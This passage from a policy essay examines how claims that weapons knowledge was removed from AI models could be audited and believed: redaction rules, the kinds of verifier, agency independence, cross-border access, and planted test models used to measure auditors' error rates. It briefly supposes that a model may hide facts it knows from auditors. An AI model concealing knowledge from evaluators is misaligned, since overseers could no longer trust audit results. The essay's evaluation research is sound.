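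She should also say what the annex contains. A useful model is the list in the Protect Democracy case, which gives each record's date, length and type, and the legal ground for withholding it. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index. An entry for Fennick's audit might read "answer key, 6 pages, withheld because it contains verified facts about a poison". The index itself can reveal sensitive information, for instance if the section on one unnamed topic is far longer than the rest, so the evaluator may need to group items.

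The lawsuit also shows that indexing records does not guarantee the release of any of them. The government listed every record and released none, because it said it could not separate any harmless part from the rest. An evaluator can prevent this by writing the public report and the annex as separate documents from the start, instead of deleting material from one full report.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already covers what developers may leave out of their published safety documents. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for them to publish summaries of their safety reports where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but lets them remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full report, except for anything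 that national security law requires the developer to redact.

That arrangement resembles a closed annex that the regulator can read. It should work reasonably well for biology and chemistry, but in a US nuclear audit, the exception could cover most of the evidence, and the AI Office might receive little more than the public does.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Having to give reasons makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result behind a vague appeal to safety. The retention rule lets someone check the redactions later, but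 it also leaves the developer with a hazardous document to guard during that time.

Both sets of rules leave the first decision about redactions to the developer, which has an interest in how the audit looks. Fennick could black out the one topic on which removal failed and truthfully give public safety as the reason. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Fennick would take a legal risk by announcing complete removal in the same document. The evaluator could reduce the temptation to hide a failure by agreeing with Fennick before the test that the public report will include the overall verdict and the number of topics on which removal failed, whatever else either side removes.

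## Who can verify removal and be believed

When the evidence from an audit sits in a closed annex, everyone else has to decide whether to trust the people who have read it. They can reasonably ask four things about whoever verifies a claim of removal:

- Does the verifier have the expertise to recognise a dangerous answer and to retrain a model?
- Does the law let the verifier see both the weapons information and the model?
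- Is the verifier independent, so that neither the developer nor a government can reward it for a convenient verdict?
- Can outsiders check its record and find out how often it is wrong?

No existing organisation does well on all four. Those with the most access to secrets usually publish the least about their work, so their records are the hardest to check, even for the readers who most need to.

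### Six kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Expertise | Lawful access | Independence | Record outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Excellent on the model, thin on weapons | Own weights and data, rarely nuclear secrets | None | What they choose to publish |
| Civil institutes, such as AISI and CAISSI | Good in biology and chemistry | Depends on developers and other agencies | From developers, but not from ministers | Partial for AISI, little recently for CAISSI |
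| Security agencies and weapons laboratories | Unmatched on nuclear weapons | Yes, for secrets | From developers, but not from the state | Almost none |
| Government-funded research centres | Strong on computing, varies on weapons | Yes, with clearances | From developers, less so from their sponsor | Little, since reports go to the sponsor |
| Private specialists | Good in biology and chemistry | Published science, rarely nuclear secrets | Depends on who pays | Methods, if the contract allows |
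| Foreign and international bodies | Varies | Not to US nuclear secrets | From the developer's government, but not from their own | Potentially good |

A developer has the unfiltered twin, the discarded documents and the engineers who know how the removal worked, so it can run far more tests than an outsider can in the same time. Developers also sometimes publish unflattering results, as Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did when they reported how much hazardous knowledge their filter had left behind. Such admissions are easy to believe because a company gains nothing by inventing a failure. Claims of success are harder to believe because the company benefits from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside auditors with deep access to companies' private information, notes that letting companies grade "their own homework" has a mixed record in many industries.

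AISI is the best argument for civil institutes. It is well staffed, it sells nothing, and The Star reported that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. An institute that wanted to please developers would presumably have found fewer. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. AISI depends on the government for most of these and on developers for access to their models, and either could withdraw that support.

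Only staff at weapons laboratories can say with authority that a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right. The laboratories also have the necessary buildings and clearances, and some experience, since NNSA has tested Claude. But a laboratory's government may want a particular company as a military supplier, or may be in a dispute with it, and outsiders never see the test. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* says the order of June 2026 strengthens the intelligence agencies and a handful of powerful companies, and favors a public standard for evaluating AI systems instead. In biology and chemistry, it seems possible to make most of the procedure public, but not the answer key.

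Private specialists can hire quickly and pay well. They can also publish their methods without asking a minister. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a market of such firms, some of them non-profit, would save the public from depending entirely on governments to have the skill and speed. The drawback is familiar from accounting. If Fennick, the invented developer, chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for a lenient one. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a model that still holds the knowledge. If Fennick hires three, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only the best verdict, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

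1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Requiring Fennick to register every audit before it starts would remove that advantage. Having a regulator choose the auditor and collect the fee from Fennick would be better still.

Foreign and international bodies have the best claim to independence from the developer's government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a precedent for an international body that verifies an absence, since it checks whether countries have undeclared nuclear material. But its inspectors can weigh uranium and take dust samples from a building without knowing how to design a weapon. An auditor checking a model for nuclear weapons knowledge would need to know the secrets themselves, which the United States can't share with most other countries.

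### Separating the standard from the verdict

Mingyan (Iris) Liu made the fullest case for research centres in October 2026, writing about Executive Order 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified benchmarks for models' cyber skills and then decides which models meet them. Liu objects to giving one agency both jobs, because nobody outside has the standing or the expertise to catch its errors. The agency might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The scheme is voluntary, and developers have less reason to take part if they can't see the tests or tell whether their rivals face the same ones.

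Liu proposes that the agencies keep the benchmarks and the final decision but leave the testing to others. The candidate testers are federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profits usually run for a sponsoring agency. The memo names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so AI developers can't become their funders. The proposal follows FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

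A fuller text of the memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes how this would work:

1. The agencies write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report, which places the model above the threshold, below it or "undetermined" on each standard.
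5. The NSA director decides, with the report in hand.

Liu roughly estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. The memo passes over CAISSI because its budget is too small for the order's 30-day timetable and because it is not a national security agency.

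The separation is incomplete because the Defense Department sponsors the centres and the NSA is part of that department. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues, correctly, that they would still be a significant improvement, because an official who wants to overrule an unwelcome result would have to overrule a written report, with logs attached, that somebody may later ask to see.

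One agency can credibly both run tests and set standards if the evidence is public. The Associated Press's November report on CAISSI, carried by ABC News, describes how the US road safety regulator crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and also prescribes safety standards. Anyone who doubts a result can buy the same car and repeat the test. Liu's argument applies more strongly to a removal audit than to crash tests, because outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions are secret.

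Some of the memo does not transfer to removal audits, because it is about cyber tests. Software can often score a test of hacking skill, since the model either breaks into the target computer or doesn't. In a removal audit, a chemist has to read the answers and decide whether an almost correct one would help a poisoner, so the centre needs expertise in weapons as well as computing. The four centres that Liu names were chosen for their work on AI and cybersecurity.

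In the nuclear field, the weapons laboratories are the obvious centres to run the test. Los Alamos is already a federally funded research centre, but its sponsor, the Energy Department, also decides what counts as Restricted Data. Having Los Alamos run the test would therefore separate testing from classification formally but not in practice. A partial solution is for one laboratory to write the questions and answer key and another to run the tests, with the pass mark fixed before either sees the model.

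The "undetermined" verdict is worth borrowing because an auditor who has to choose between "removed" and "still present" will be tempted to call an inconclusive test a pass, especially if the developer is waiting to release the model.

A new centre could avoid the Defense Department altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one under the Commerce Department, which could pay more than the civil service does. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government staff. The proposal says that much of the work would not involve classified information, but that staff might need clearances to test whether a model could leak specific secret data, a task close to a removal audit. It also lists the known weaknesses of such centres. Their missions tend to expand, and agencies have renewed contracts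 without much openness about the alternatives. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its centres after concerns about how it managed them, and drew complaints of micromanagement. Recent centres have taken 12 to 18 months to set up, during which a developer might release several models.

### CAISSI's independence

CAISI is the civilian body that would most naturally audit an American developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the earlier agreements CAISI's parent, NIST, made with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier companies. By May 2026 the government had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

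Its resources have not kept up. The Associated Press reported in November that its budget is about an eighth of AISI's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc reported in July (*Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director.

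Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, had described a more formal plan in October, under which three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said the department's secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

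Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about matters such as bioweapons, and that CAISSI's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since CAISSI could get the chemists and computers it needs while becoming less believable.

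There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports on models, so outsiders could not easily tell if someone had. A fixed publication schedule would help, even with one-page reports, because a missing or late report would at least prompt questions. It would also help to require CAISSI's technical staff to sign the verdict and any official who overrules them to do so in writing.

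A removal audit would test this independence more than most of the centre's work does. If CAISI found weapons-relevant knowledge in a model that the government was promoting abroad as safe, the developer would want the finding kept quiet, and so might the officials to whom the centre's staff report. CAISI would face no such conflict over a Chinese model, so its published criticism of DeepSeek is weak evidence of how it would treat an American one.

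### Audits that cross borders

A foreign verifier needs access to the model as well as expertise, and in September 2026 AISI nearly lost that access. In *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, a report for City AM, Koopman (2026) writes that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before companies shared models with allies, and added, "Because they’re American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying access was at first limited to US organisations. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

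Citing Politico, Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request for companies to keep models from the British verifier came from Cairncross's office. Under the plan reported in October, Cairncross would also help supervise the American verifier, which would give one office a good deal of influence over who finds out what a model knows.

By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* had already suggested that withholding one model might have been a single decision rather than a policy, since AISI had received the Mythos preview in April.

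AISI's access to models is voluntary for developers and, as it turned out, subject to a foreign government's wishes. Even a brief interruption matters to an auditor of removal, because an open-weight model has to be audited before its release. A late audit of a closed model is much less harmful, since the developer can still change or withdraw the model. AISI would do well to seek a firm promise of early access to open-weight models and be more relaxed about closed ones.

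The European Union has stronger legal powers but less expertise of its own. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it. The Commission's AI Office has also sought outside contractors to help assess such models, including their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Contractors could do this well in biology and chemistry. For nuclear weapons, they would have to rely on proxy questions, because a contract with the Commission would not entitle them to see Restricted Data. France has its own nuclear secrets, but sharing them with a contractor from a country without nuclear weapons would raise the same treaty problem.

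A country that is not allowed to see the evidence still has several options. For example, Norway's regulator might have to decide whether to rely on Fennick's claim that its model lacks nuclear weapons knowledge, when the only detailed audit took place in an American laboratory.

- It can run its own audit in biology and chemistry, where it needs no American secrets. If Fennick's claims turn out to be exaggerated there, the regulator has a reason to doubt the nuclear claim too.
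- It can write nuclear proxy questions from university physics and have them run in a secure enclave, so that Fennick doesn't see them.
- It can ask the laboratory for facts about the procedure, such as the pass mark, the number of experts and the laboratory's error rate on models whose contents somebody else already knew.
- It can ask a government that has seen the evidence, most plausibly the British one, whether it agrees with the verdict.
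- It can treat the claim as unproven and insist on safeguards that would still work if the knowledge were there, such as monitoring how people use the model.

Relying on an ally is the cheapest of these, and Britain's cyber agency gave an example of it in December.

### Confirming a discovery and confirming an absence

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they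 are restricting access to the research.

The public therefore had to take a serious technical claim on trust, much as it would with a secret audit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it.

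This is decent evidence, though the British agency relied on the Americans for the information and has close ties to them. The companies' behaviour also supports the claim. They brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step they would be unlikely to take if the problem weren't real.

Secrecy still caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Anthropic had published unrelated research that week on a theoretical attack against newer cryptographic standards, and the NSA's first warning left it unclear whether the two were connected. Anyone who confirms a secret audit should at least state exactly which model and which claim the confirmation covers.

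A discovery is much easier to confirm than an absence because one example is enough. Suppose a woman says she has a fast way to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one. A sceptic multiplies two primes in private and gives her the result, 8,051. She replies with 83 and 97, which he can check in a few seconds by multiplying them. If she keeps doing this with numbers hundreds of digits long, he has to believe her, although he has learned nothing about her method.

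Fennick can't offer a demonstration like that. To show that its model lacks knowledge of tarrowine, the invented poison, it has to rule out every relevant fact, every way of asking and every way of retraining the model. Suppose that the subject consists of 2,000 separate facts, that an auditor tests 200 of them at random, and that the model knows none of the 200. Each remaining fact had a nine in ten chance of escaping the sample. If the model still knew 28 facts, the chance that the auditor missed them all would be

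0.9²⁸ ≈ 5%.

Even after a perfect result on 200 questions, a couple of dozen facts could remain in the model. In practice the auditor is worse off, because nobody has a complete list of facts to sample from at random, and a model may hide facts it knows.

A confirmed weakness in an algorithm also stays confirmed, but a finding that knowledge is absent can become outdated because someone may later invent a better way to recover it. The verdict on Fennick's model should therefore include the date and the general kinds of test that the model withstood.

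Passing a model requires a more trusted verifier than failing one. An auditor who reports that removal failed can show one recovered fact to a cleared expert from another organisation, who can confirm it without repeating her audit. Outsiders can therefore believe a failing verdict even from a verifier they only half trust, provided that somebody else has seen the evidence.

According to the joint statement, in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Removal could earn trust in the same way, up to a point. Fennick could pay vetted researchers for every tarrowine fact they recover, with a toxicologist as referee, and publish how many people tried and how many hours they spent. But while anyone may attack a published cryptographic algorithm and describe the attempt, Fennick would have to choose its attackers carefully and keep their methods confidential.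 It would also be paying people to become good at recovering dangerous knowledge.

### Checking the auditors

Using two verifiers reduces the damage if one is careless or under pressure. If each has a 10% chance of passing a model that still holds the knowledge, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass it 1% of the time.

Their mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated. Suppose that half of each verifier's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a topic that neither thought to ask about. Both then miss those cases, which are 5% of the total. In the other 95%, each misses about 5.3%, so the chance that both wrongly pass the model is

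0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

The second audit has roughly halved the error, though a reader might have expected a 90% drop. To reduce the error further, the verifiers should recruit experts from different institutions, write their own questions from different sources and compare findings only after both have recorded a verdict.

Britain and the United States have part of the framework for this. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* records an agreement between the two countries' institutes to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. Joint testing helps teams learn how to test, but if they use the same questions, they will all miss whatever those questions leave out. To verify removal, it would be better for the institutes to share the model but keep separate question sets. That would mean guarding a second answer key, which is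 acceptable in biology and chemistry but harder to justify for nuclear weapons.

Where a second audit would spread too many secrets, a small panel of cleared reviewers could read the annex. Three people might answer a fixed list of questions in public:

- Did the evaluator set the pass mark before the test?
- Did the questions cover the facts that would help an attacker most?
- Did anyone leave out an unfavourable result?
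- Does the public summary match the evidence?

Each member should be free to publish a dissent, even just the word "no" beside one of the questions. The agency that ran the audit should not appoint the panel or be able to dismiss it. In a nuclear audit, most candidates will have spent their careers in the weapons laboratories, so the panel will be independent of Fennick but not of the people who did the testing. A British member with the right clearance would be slightly more independent of the testers, if the two countries' nuclear agreement could cover the work. The panel also reads only what others have recorded, so it can notice that the evaluator never ran a relearning test but can't find out what the test would have shown.

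Planted test models deal with a different weakness, which is that nobody knows how often any auditor is wrong. The procedure might go like this:

1. A university laboratory invents a harmless subject, say 100 facts about the habits of an imaginary bird, and trains 40 models.
2. Twenty of the models never see the facts. The other twenty learn them, and the laboratory then suppresses the knowledge in various ways. In some it leaves only five facts behind.
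3. The auditor receives the models without labels and treats each as a real case.
4. The laboratory compares the verdicts with what it knows and publishes the number of mistakes of each kind.

The test includes models without the facts because an auditor who failed every model would never miss any knowledge but would be useless. Because the subject is harmless, the laboratory can publish all the questions, answers and weights afterwards, and anyone can check the result. An agency that can't reveal anything about its tests for nuclear knowledge could still take part and have a public error rate.

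Small trials don't prove much. If the auditor catches all twenty models with hidden knowledge, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 5%, she would have to catch 59 out of 59. The trial should also be repeated when removal methods change.

The planted knowledge has to resemble real hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge added late is easier to remove, so the laboratory would need to mix the bird facts into the original training text and train each model from scratch, which is affordable only for small models. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released with *Deep Ignorance* could be used for practice in biology, since the filtering of their training data is known, but an auditor might recognise them.

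Planted models test the auditor's method but provide little evidence about the quality of her secret questions. A team could detect every hidden fact about an imaginary bird and still miss the most important fact about a real poison. A weapons laboratory could run a second trial internally to see whether its auditors can detect a few classified facts it has trained into models, and let the cleared panel confirm the score. Because those models would contain real secrets, the laboratory should do this only for the nuclear part of an audit, use small models, and destroy them when the panel has finished.
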